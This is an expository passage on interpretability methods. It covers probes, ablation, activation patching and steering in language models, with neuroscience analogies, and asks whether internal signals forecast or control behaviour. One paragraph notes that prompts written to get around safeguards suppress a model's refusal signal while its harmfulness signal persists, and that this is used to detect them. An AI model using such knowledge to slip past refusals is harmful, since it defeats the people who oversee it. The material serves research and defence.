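An efference copy lets the same signal serve both as a command to the muscles and as the input a forward model uses to predict what the eyes will see next. Active inference also gives the signal both roles, though the two theories disagree about what it represents. In *Waking and dreaming consciousness*, descending signals from the system that controls the eyes both cause the eyes to move and carry information to the visual system about what it is about to see.

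Experimenters can separate a signal's role in prediction from its role in control if it travels along a different route for each. Sommer and Wurtz silenced a relay in the thalamus that carries a copy of eye-movement commands to the frontal cortex, which damaged the prediction but not the command itself. Monkeys could still make single eye movements normally, but when they had to make two in quick succession to remembered targets, the second tended to miss, as if the brain had not fully allowed for the first.

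### What silencing and stimulation can establish

MT neurons mainly represent the motion on the screen, but silencing MT badly impaired the monkeys' choices because the monkeys use that information to choose. The signal therefore affects the choice without setting a goal for it. Silencing can help distinguish a cause from a correlate, but it doesn't show the signal's direction of fit, meaning whether it describes the world or sets a goal.

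Silencing one area can disrupt others connected to it, so damage to behaviour may not come from the silenced area. A lack of damage may mean only that other areas have taken over, as Jeurissen and colleagues showed. Muscimol lasts long enough for this to happen within a session. Faster methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an experiment that used light to suppress MT neurons and found compensation within a single trial.

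Stimulation avoids the problem of a missing area, but its effects can be hard to interpret. In an earlier experiment that Jeurissen and colleagues describe, electrical stimulation of LIP slightly biased monkeys towards the target that the stimulated neurons represented. Katz and colleagues object that such stimulation also activates connected areas, so the bias may not have come from LIP. Stimulation also produces an artificial pattern of activity, which can have effects that the neurons' natural activity doesn't.

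An intervention is more informative when it changes one part of behaviour and spares others. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports an experiment on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. Silencing one side made monkeys behave as though they needed more evidence before choosing the target on the opposite side. In the model fitted to their choices and response times, the threshold for that target rose by 31.9%. This suggests that the structure helps to end the decision, which a general drop in accuracy would not have shown. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (2018) cites an experiment in which silencing an area that plans reaches affected only free choices made with the hand.

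Even a very precise drug silences neurons, though, and one group of neurons can carry several signals. In the 1-2-3-Go study, most neurons reflected both the command that set the speed of the activity and the prediction of the next event. Silencing them would remove both signals, so it couldn't show which one affects the movement.

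## What a probe can show by reading a network

Researchers can record every number an artificial network computes, whereas electrodes pick up only a small sample of a brain's signals. Probes read the network's numbers, and some predict what a language model will do before it writes anything. A correct prediction doesn't show whether the signal the probe read is a forecast of the behavior, a command that causes it, or only a correlate.

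### How researchers train and score a probe

Suppose researchers want to know in advance whether a model will refuse a question. They give it a thousand questions and save the hidden state h at one layer, at the last token of each prompt. They label each hidden state 1 if the model went on to refuse and 0 if it answered. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

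P(refusal | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is the list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. For example, if h is (1.5, 0.5), w is (2, −1) and b is −1, then w · h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the probe's error on the labelled examples.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simpler method to predict a model's yes-or-no answer before the model starts reasoning. The method subtracts the average hidden state before a "no" from the average before a "yes", then measures how closely a new hidden state points in the resulting direction.

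Researchers test a probe on examples it wasn't trained on. Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is common. If a model refuses 27% of the time, a probe that never predicts a refusal is right 73% of the time. Many papers therefore report the *AUROC*, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Reporting the layer with the best test result also inflates the score, so *Why2Speak* (2026) chooses the layer using only the training data.

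In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models that reason in writing before they act. Just before the reasoning began, the probes could predict with an AUROC above 0.9 whether the model would call a tool, such as a music player's volume control. Based on this result and on steering experiments, Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice of action before they deliberate in text.

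### Other explanations for a successful probe

A probe can predict an action by inferring it from information in the prompt, without reading anything like a decision. In the tool-calling test, each prompt contained a request and a list of available tools, which could be empty. Anyone who saw an empty list could predict that the model wouldn't call a tool. The network computes its hidden state from the prompt, so the hidden state probably also encodes whether the list was empty, whether or not the model has selected an action.

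A probe may also track another property that usually accompanies the label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true. The probes failed on simple variations such as negated statements, which suggests they had picked up features that only correlated with truth in their training examples.

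The probe may instead do the computation itself. Suppose a hidden state stores two numbers that the network never adds. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it can add the numbers itself and predict whether their total is above ten.

### Early controls and their limits

Before 2025, most work on these problems concerned grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success came from the probe itself. Their probes read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language network. As a *control task*, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

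A linear probe identified 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A more complex probe, with an extra layer, identified about as many of the real tags (97.3%) but 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The complex probe's high accuracy on the real tags was therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

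Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memory is part of knowing a language. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, since their aim is to estimate how much information the hidden state holds:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

T is the tag and R is the hidden state. H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. One study compared the hidden states of the language network BERT with a simple vector for each word that ignores its context. For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits. Knowing BERT's hidden state left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the tag and knowing the simple vector left 0.39, so BERT's use of context removed only another 0.16 bits.

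Pimentel and colleagues also prove that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about the tags as the original sentence, provided that different sentences never produce identical hidden states. The hidden states can't add information because they are computed from the sentence. Likewise, if a model always writes its most probable token, the prompt determines everything it will write, and a perfect classifier could predict every refusal from the prompt alone. So a probe can show at most that the network has made the information easier to extract, and researchers had hardly begun to define "easier" precisely.

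Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode only what their task requires. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still read tense from one network's hidden states with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word vectors the networks were given at the start. Without those, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

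Ravichander and colleagues found the same with artificial strings of letters. The task was to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and they inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" far more often than chance, although the letter had nothing to do with the task. They conclude that probes shouldn't be used to identify the information a network relies on.

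Later researchers have both questioned and adapted control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among hidden states from the same position. The original probes did better in all 50 cases, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC on average.

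### Comparing the probe with the prompt

When a probe predicts what a model will do, an important control is a classifier that sees only the prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), in its study of unsafe prompts, tries several classifiers based on words, word pairs, short letter sequences, or just the prompt's length. If a probe does no better than these classifiers, there is little reason to think it reads anything about the model.

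*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared its probes with four such baselines. The probes read the hidden state before the first token of the answer and predicted whether the model would refuse or confidently give a wrong answer. They beat the best baseline by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the lead was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between splits of the data.

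When Kazei looked only at questions about events after Qwen's training data ended, the probe's lead in predicting refusals grew to 9.6 points. The topic of the questions therefore does not seem to explain Qwen's result, even though all 147 of its refusals were to such questions and nearly all of those questions mention a year. But the probe led by at most 3 points when predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct. Kazei's explanation is that refusing is something the model does, so its last hidden states must lead to it, while correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

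Kazei also converted the refusal probe's weights into scores for possible next tokens to see what the probe was detecting. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", and almost all of Qwen's refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff". So the probe mainly detected that Qwen was about to write "As", rather than a general signal that it lacked the answer.

Probes have had mixed results in predicting success at harder tasks. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues used a probe to predict whether a small mathematics model would solve a problem. The probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for predictions from the problem's words and 0.61 from its length. For another small model, problem length was a better predictor than the linear probe, at 0.73 against 0.68. When they had GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%,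 but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76, so the network still held much of the information in a form that the linear probe couldn't read.

A probe can beat a text classifier without reading anything particular to the model, because the classifier may be bad at judging how hard a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison. It tested whether probes on a different model's hidden states, after that model had read the same question, could predict whether the first model would answer correctly. These probes usually did about as well as probes on the first model's own hidden states. But the models succeeded or failed together on 75–80% of questions, which could have hidden a real difference. On the questions where one succeeded and the other failed, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage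 of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

A model's output probabilities can also contain the information that a probe reads. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's confidence in the right answer to a physics problem would drop when they changed an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. The probe's AUROC was 0.760, well above the 0.651 for a classifier given the words. But a classifier given only the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, which was not statistically distinguishable from the probe's result.

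### Looking for paths the model did not choose

A model's answer doesn't show whether it represented the alternatives it rejected. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looked for such representations, partly because of the hippocampal sweeps in rats. It distinguishes *future-directed content*, which is information about what might happen later, from *prospective computation*, the process that builds or updates this information, and *causal guidance*, the information's influence on the choice. Finding future-directed content with a probe doesn't establish prospective computation or causal guidance.

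Each problem listed rules for moving between states with arbitrary names, along with the rewards at the ends of the paths. The model, Gemma-4-31B-it, had to answer A or B for the first move. The probe's task was to identify the second state on the path the model was about to reject, using the model's hidden state just before the answer. Sion had planned to use the last state on that path, but in all 300 pilot problems it had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could have found it without following any path.

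The probe chose among six candidates. Sion tested it on pairs of related problems and counted a pair only if the probe got both right. Guessing would achieve this about 0.028 of the time (1/6 × 1/6). Sion fixed the probe and the success criterion in advance and opened the test data once. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no hidden states, scored 0.195. The probe beat only one of the four baselines it had to beat to meet the criterion.

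This failure was weak evidence about the model, because the probe couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt linked directly to the chosen action. The probe represented each candidate by fixed vectors for the pieces of its name, which carry no information about its place in the problem. Sion replaced these with hidden states recorded where the candidate's name appeared in the prompt, and the new probe got 68.8% of the pairs right on development data.

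The probe's score of 0.688 couldn't show that the model represented the rejected path. The task had only two states at the second step, one on each path, so a decoder that identified the state on the chosen path could find the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.818, higher than the probe.

Sion then designed matched problems in which elimination wouldn't work. The rejected path now split into two branches, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In the second problem of each pair, Sion swapped the branches without changing the model's choice or the list of candidates. The swapped rules came after the points in the prompt where Sion recorded the hidden states for the two candidates. A language model's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so these recordings were identical in both problems.

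A decoder given only the choice and these recordings must output the same answer both times. The correct answer has changed, so it can be right at most once, and its accuracy can't exceed 0.5. To do better, it needs information from the hidden state just before the answer.

Sion also corrected the scoring. The chance level was first set at 0.25, because a decoder that guesses independently in each of the two problems gets both right a quarter of the time. But a decoder that always changes its answer between the problems, without knowing which order is correct, gets both right half the time. In simulations of this case, the original rule gave a false positive every time, so Sion scored the problems individually and compared the result with 0.5.

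The first run scored 0.479 and was inconclusive, because the probe identified the first state on the *chosen* path with an accuracy of only 0.399, below the 0.80 that Sion required. With more training data, that accuracy rose to 0.886, and the probe also identified the chosen path's continuation with an accuracy of 0.756. For the rejected path it scored 0.521, with p = 0.18, so chance alone would produce a result at least this high about 18% of the time.

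A score this close to 0.5 isn't evidence that the model represented the rejected path, but it doesn't rule this out. The 95% interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect is possible. Sion estimated that even a new test with 600 groups of problems would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02. The experiment also covered only one model, one kind of probe and one position in the prompt. The probe could read some information about paths, since it succeeded with the chosen path, but the model might represent rejected paths in a form the probe couldn't read.

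A clearly higher score would also have been ambiguous. The two prompts differ in their rules, and the hidden state could reflect this difference even if the model had not followed the path forwards. The model could also have worked backwards from the reward. The probe scored 0.703 when the swapped rules came *before* the recordings, but then the recordings could also differ between the two problems.

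### The strongest claim that reading supports

Changing the prompt, as Sion did, changes the evidence about a future event, much as opening the window does in the room with the wall display. If a probe's output tracks these changes in new problems, and the probe beats both the prompt-only classifiers and the model's own output probabilities, the result supports a fairly strong claim that the hidden state contains information about the event before it happens, that a simple probe can extract this information, and that none of the tested alternatives explains the probe's success.

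That is enough for many practical uses. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose a suitable model for each mathematics problem. On one benchmark, this matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

However, changing the prompt can't separate forecasts from commands or mere correlates, because a command to refuse should also depend on the question, and a correlate will change whenever its cause does. To identify a command, researchers still need an equivalent of the hand test.

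## Experiments that change a network's internal signals

Researchers can perform a very exact version of the hand test on a neural network by overwriting numbers in the network during a run and letting the calculation continue from there. They usually remove a signal, replace it with the signal from another input, or push it in a chosen direction.

### Removing information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT relies on the grammatical information that probes can read from it. They deleted one property at a time from the hidden states that feed BERT's word-predicting layer, then measured how many words it still predicted correctly.

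To delete a property, they first train a linear probe to read it. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction w, and the researchers subtract whatever each hidden state contains along w:

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

The weighted sum w · h′ is then always zero, so this probe can no longer tell the examples apart. Other directions may still encode the property, so the researchers train a new probe on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

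Erasing the part-of-speech information required removing 264 of the 768 directions. Removing that many could harm the predictions no matter what the directions contained, so the researchers also removed 264 random directions as a control.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Words right before | Words right after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
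| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Where phrases begin | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could usually tell where phrases begin, but BERT predicted words just as well after the researchers removed that information. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random control did. Accuracy recovered when the researchers gave the network the part-of-speech labels back and retrained its last step, so losing this property was enough to explain the damage. The result for grammatical relations is harder to use because removing them took 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

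The finding about phrases applies to only one point in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer require them by the end. In these tests, BERT's input also included the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers might still use the same information in another form.

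### Swapping hidden states between inputs

*Activation patching* replaces part of a network's state with the corresponding part from another run. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinet". The researcher runs the network on the plural sentence and saves the hidden state at "keys", then runs it on the singular sentence but overwrites the hidden state at "key" with the saved one. If the network now continues with "are" instead of "is", the saved state carried something that later layers use to choose the verb.

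Swapping the whole hidden state transfers everything the network has stored there. A narrower swap changes the state along only one direction, w. If h_t is the state being changed and h_s is the saved one, the new state is

ĥ = h_t + (w · h_s − w · h_t) w.

Suppose the plural state's component along w is 3 and the singular state's is −1. The formula adds 4w to the singular state and leaves its components perpendicular to w unchanged.

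*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find such directions, called *distributed alignment search*. It leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts the directions until swapping values along them produces the intended answers as often as possible. A probe's direction instead comes from training the probe to sort hidden states by label, and that training doesn't measure what happens when someone changes the hidden states along that direction.

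### Why a good probe can steer badly

Steering needs no second input. If v is the chosen direction and a is the strength of the push, the new hidden state is

h′ = h + a v.

A common choice for v is the *mean difference*, the average hidden state for examples with some property minus the average for examples without it. Another is to reuse the weights of a probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two choices with a family of directions:

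w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the mean difference, and Σ_W is the covariance within each class, which measures how much examples with the same label vary. I is the identity matrix, and ∝ means that only the direction matters, so each result can be scaled to length 1. When λ is zero, the formula gives the direction that best separates the classes if both are normally distributed with the same covariance. As λ grows, the covariance matters less and the direction approaches the mean difference.

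For example, a hidden state might have two numbers. The class averages differ by Δμ = (2, 1), and within each class the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. With λ = 0, we find the best probe by dividing each difference by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), or (0.12, 0.99) when scaled to length 1. This probe points almost entirely along the second axis. The mean difference, also scaled to length 1, is (0.89, 0.45), which points mostly along the first axis.

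| λ | Direction | Probe's AUROC | Movement along the first axis per unit push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best probe) | (0.12, 0.99) | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| very large (mean difference) | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The first axis has the larger gap between the classes, but examples of the same class are widely scattered along it. The second has a smaller gap and much less scatter, so the probe relies on it. If the network's behaviour depends on the first axis, a unit push along the probe's direction changes the behaviour only about a seventh as much as a unit push along the mean difference.

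Pushing seven times harder would make up the difference, but it would also move the second number by about 7, or 14 times its usual standard deviation. If the behaviour depended on the second axis instead, the probe would be the better steering direction. The best steering direction therefore depends on what later layers do with each axis, and the labelled examples contain no information about that. In the first case, the second axis is like the display that copied the heater's timer, which predicted the temperature well but had no effect on it.

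### Testing the gap in language models

Sadeghi and Becker looked for this gap in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. For each they computed 14 directions, ranging from near the best-probe end of the family to the mean difference. A harder push increases both the effect on the concept and the side effects, so they compared directions at a fixed side effect. They measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences, then compared the effects on the concept at the strengths where that change reached the same small value.

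The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best directions for steering were much closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. On truthfulness, the direction near the best probe shifted the model towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, depth and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probes were. That count would include any ties, but in the main experiment, which used one depth per model, the ranges for the best steering directions and the best probes never overlapped.

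The sentiment results are less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. Much of that advantage came from probing and steering on different texts. With matched texts, it disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, although the best probe and the best steering direction still differed. The experiment measured changes in the relative probability of answers or words, which can shift without changing the model's answer.

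Directions other than the mean difference can also steer well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a developer's standing instructions conflict with a user's request, for example when one asks for structured data and the other for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer's instructions in only 10% of such conflicts. After the outcomes were balanced, a probe predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts.

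The researchers then tried to make the model side with the developer in four of the conflicts. Without steering, it did so in 13.2% of its coherent responses. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53.0%. At a somewhat lower strength, the average reached 39.5%, while the four probes used separately gave 11% to 26%. So probe weights can make a good steering direction, but a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its weights will steer the model.

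Balp-Straffon and colleagues count only coherent responses when they measure compliance, because one setting appeared to raise compliance to 0.276 while 98.3% of its responses were stuck in repetition. Even with this rule, their automatic check accepted a response in the future tense as obeying an instruction to use the present tense. The steering results cover one model and four conflicts, and steering had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements.

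Sometimes no direction works as a control signal. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions, before the model had stated an answer, and predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Predictions based on the model's confidence in its own tokens had an AUROC of 0.515. The probe succeeded partly by recognising hard questions, but on a second set of questions it also scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the *same* question 74% of the time.

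Kirin tested seven ways to choose a direction that would make the model answer correctly more often. Four of the directions were a probe's weights, a rescaled version of those weights, the gradient of a probe's score, and the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. The other three came from small trained add-ons, one of which was rewarded for correct answers. None consistently improved the model's success on new questions. The rewarded add-on did better during training, but on 12 new tasks it was no better than a random push of the same size.

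The mean difference failed too, so the two-axis example can't be the whole explanation. Kirin suspects that training never tied these directions to outcomes. Or perhaps no single push can supply the many correct steps a proof needs, in which case the signal would be a forecast or a by-product of how the reasoning is going. But the evaluations were small, and the steering directions came from older probes than the one that scored 0.758, so a working direction may still exist.

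### The same push in different contexts

A direction can also steer well in one sentence and fail in another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

The concept's probability, P, is the total probability of the words that express it. *Capacity* is how much the push changes the model's output. *Alignment* is the correlation between those changes and the concept's words, so it is negative if the push favours other words. *Responsiveness* depends on how likely the concept's words already are, and equals √(P(1 − P)). This is 0.5 when P is 50% and about 0.1 when P is 1%, so with the other factors equal, the same push would have about a fifth of the effect at 1% that it has at 50%.

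Shafran and Geva tested this on four models and 50 concepts, steering with mean differences. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering towards a concept could make the model less likely to express it.

Their example is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". A push towards "green" had 3.2 times as much effect on the next word when they applied it at the earlier word "green" as at the end of the prompt. The end had more than three times the capacity of earlier positions, but the push was much less aligned there (0.14 against 0.88).

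The output was mainly sensitive to the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model. That is roughly 1% of those available, and the directions varied with the context. Shafran and Geva used this to build what they call causal probes. They averaged the sensitivity over many examples, kept the 128 most influential directions, and trained a linear probe that could use only those.

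Causal probes steered better than ordinary ones. On a score that combined how well the output expressed the concept with how fluent it was, the median gains were 17% for Llama, 23% for Mistral, 57% for Qwen and 118% for Gemma. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes therefore relied partly on directions that helped detect the concept but barely affected the output. However, causal probes often only matched the mean difference at steering, so they are more useful as evidence for the explanation than for improving steering.

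These results weaken the case for calling a direction a control signal without specifying the prompts on which it acts as one. If a push along that direction fails on a handful of prompts, the cause may be low responsiveness or poor alignment, and the same signal could still control the model's behaviour on others.

### Judging a request and refusing it

Interventions can also separate two signals that produce the same behaviour. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found two different signals in chat models by reading hidden states at two positions. At the last token of the user's request, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Researchers already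 knew of a direction that makes chat models refuse requests, and had often taken it to represent how harmful a request is.

Pushing along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell the signals apart from refusals alone. They therefore added a question to each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

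The second result is weaker evidence than the first. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers explained that the refusal direction seems mostly to promote words of refusal, including "No". The push might therefore have kept the answer at "No" even if it had also changed the model's judgement. The change to "Certainly" doesn't have this problem, because a signal that merely promoted refusal should have pushed the answer the other way.

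The harmfulness signal describes the request, and this description helps cause refusals, much as the motion signals in area MT affected the monkeys' choices. Some prompts written to get around a model's safeguards lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, so Zhao and colleagues could use the harmfulness signal to detect them. On one model, it caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a separate safety classifier.

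### A signal that acquired a new use

A signal can also gain an effect through further training. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version given extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Unlike the original, this version often backtracks, breaking off with "Wait" or "Hmm" to try another approach.

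The researchers ran both models on the same written reasoning. For each model, they computed a mean-difference direction from hidden states about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical. Adding the original model's direction to the descendant made it backtrack more, about as effectively as adding the descendant's own direction did. Neither direction made the original model backtrack.

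The original model therefore already had the signal, and further training gave it a new effect. It is unknown what the signal represents in the original model, but Ward and colleagues think it captures something more abstract, because it doesn't directly raise the probability of "Wait". Recording the original model's hidden states could not have revealed the signal's control role, because that role depends on later parts of the network that training had not yet changed.

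The direction also steers well but makes a poor probe, which is the opposite of the usual gap. It was active through much of the text, including where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

### States the network never enters

An intervention is meant to reveal how a network normally works, but it may put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the natural states for a class fill a circle of radius 1 around their average, at (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of a state at (1, 0) with the second coordinate of a state at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though both coordinates came from real runs. They found similar shifts in real models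 with several common intervention methods.

Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part of the state, but it misleads researchers if the unnatural state activates a route through the network that real inputs never use, because the expected answer can appear for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen planted such routes in four language models to see whether researchers would notice. The routes stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed a later layer outside its usual range. Because Liu and Chen could switch them off, they knew which of 1.4 million interventions depended on the routes.

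One check is to measure how far an altered state lies from natural ones. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at detecting successes that depended on a planted route, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. The altered states in those successes tended to lie closer to natural states than those in genuine successes. Methods that search for an effective direction were especially prone to relying on the planted routes. On the same task, when the planted routes drove later neurons outside their usual range, the routes accounted for more than half the effect in 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes.

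Liu and Chen's own check limits later neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect remains. It worked well when the planted route made individual neurons unusually active, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00, but was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only their combination was unusual.

Experiments with planted routes show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successes on singular and plural verbs looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are evidence that the most visible kind of hidden route is rare in those models,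 but the check can miss the other kind.

### Backups and borrowed effects

Removing a signal from a network can fail to reveal a real cause if another signal can do the same job, as can silencing part of a brain. Suppose a network refuses a request when either of two signals is on, and harmful requests switch on both. Removing either signal alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both would stop the refusals. Later layers may also compensate for a change, which Liu and Chen mention as a complication for any method used to reason about effects later in the network.

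Steering would reveal both signals in this example, because adding either one during a harmless request would cause a refusal. If the network instead needed both signals at once to refuse, removing either would stop the refusal, but adding only one during a harmless request would not cause one. Removal tests whether a signal is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether it is sufficient, so a negative result from one doesn't predict the result of the other.

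Successful steering still doesn't show that the signal normally controls what the model does. A portable heater would warm the room with the wall display, but that wouldn't show that a portable heater usually heats the room. Sadeghi and Becker found that pushing models towards "I don't know" made them withhold 18–44% of the wrong answers they had been unsure of. Random pushes with the same side effect made them withhold 1–9%, so almost any disturbance would have made them withhold some of those answers. Adding random noise also made the reasoning model in Ward and colleagues' experiment write "Wait" more often.

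A stronger test takes ordinary inputs on which the signal naturally differs and swaps only that signal between them, keeping it at its natural size. If the behaviour swaps too, and still does when later neurons are clamped to their usual range, the signal probably controls the behaviour on those inputs. This wouldn't show that the signal is the only cause. The reasoning model sometimes backtracked when Ward and colleagues' direction was absent, so something else must have triggered the backtracking then.

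## Do language models plan the words they are about to write?

A language model may contain a signal for "rabbit" several words before it writes "rabbit". Because the model itself writes the word, the signal could be a prediction of the word, part of what causes the model to write it, or both. A person can likewise both predict and decide the same action.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two requirements for calling such a signal a plan. It must cause the model to write the later word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that signal may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" in any case, so the signal meets only the first requirement. In "Someone who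 handles financial records is an accountant", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows, so a signal for "accountant" could meet both requirements.

### Reading later words from an earlier state

Early work tested only whether a model's hidden states contained information about later words. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model's next two tokens are "New" and "York". The researchers copied the hidden state at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt, which they had tuned to bring out whatever the state contained. In tests like this, the run produced the second token correctly about 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for guessing from the previous token alone.

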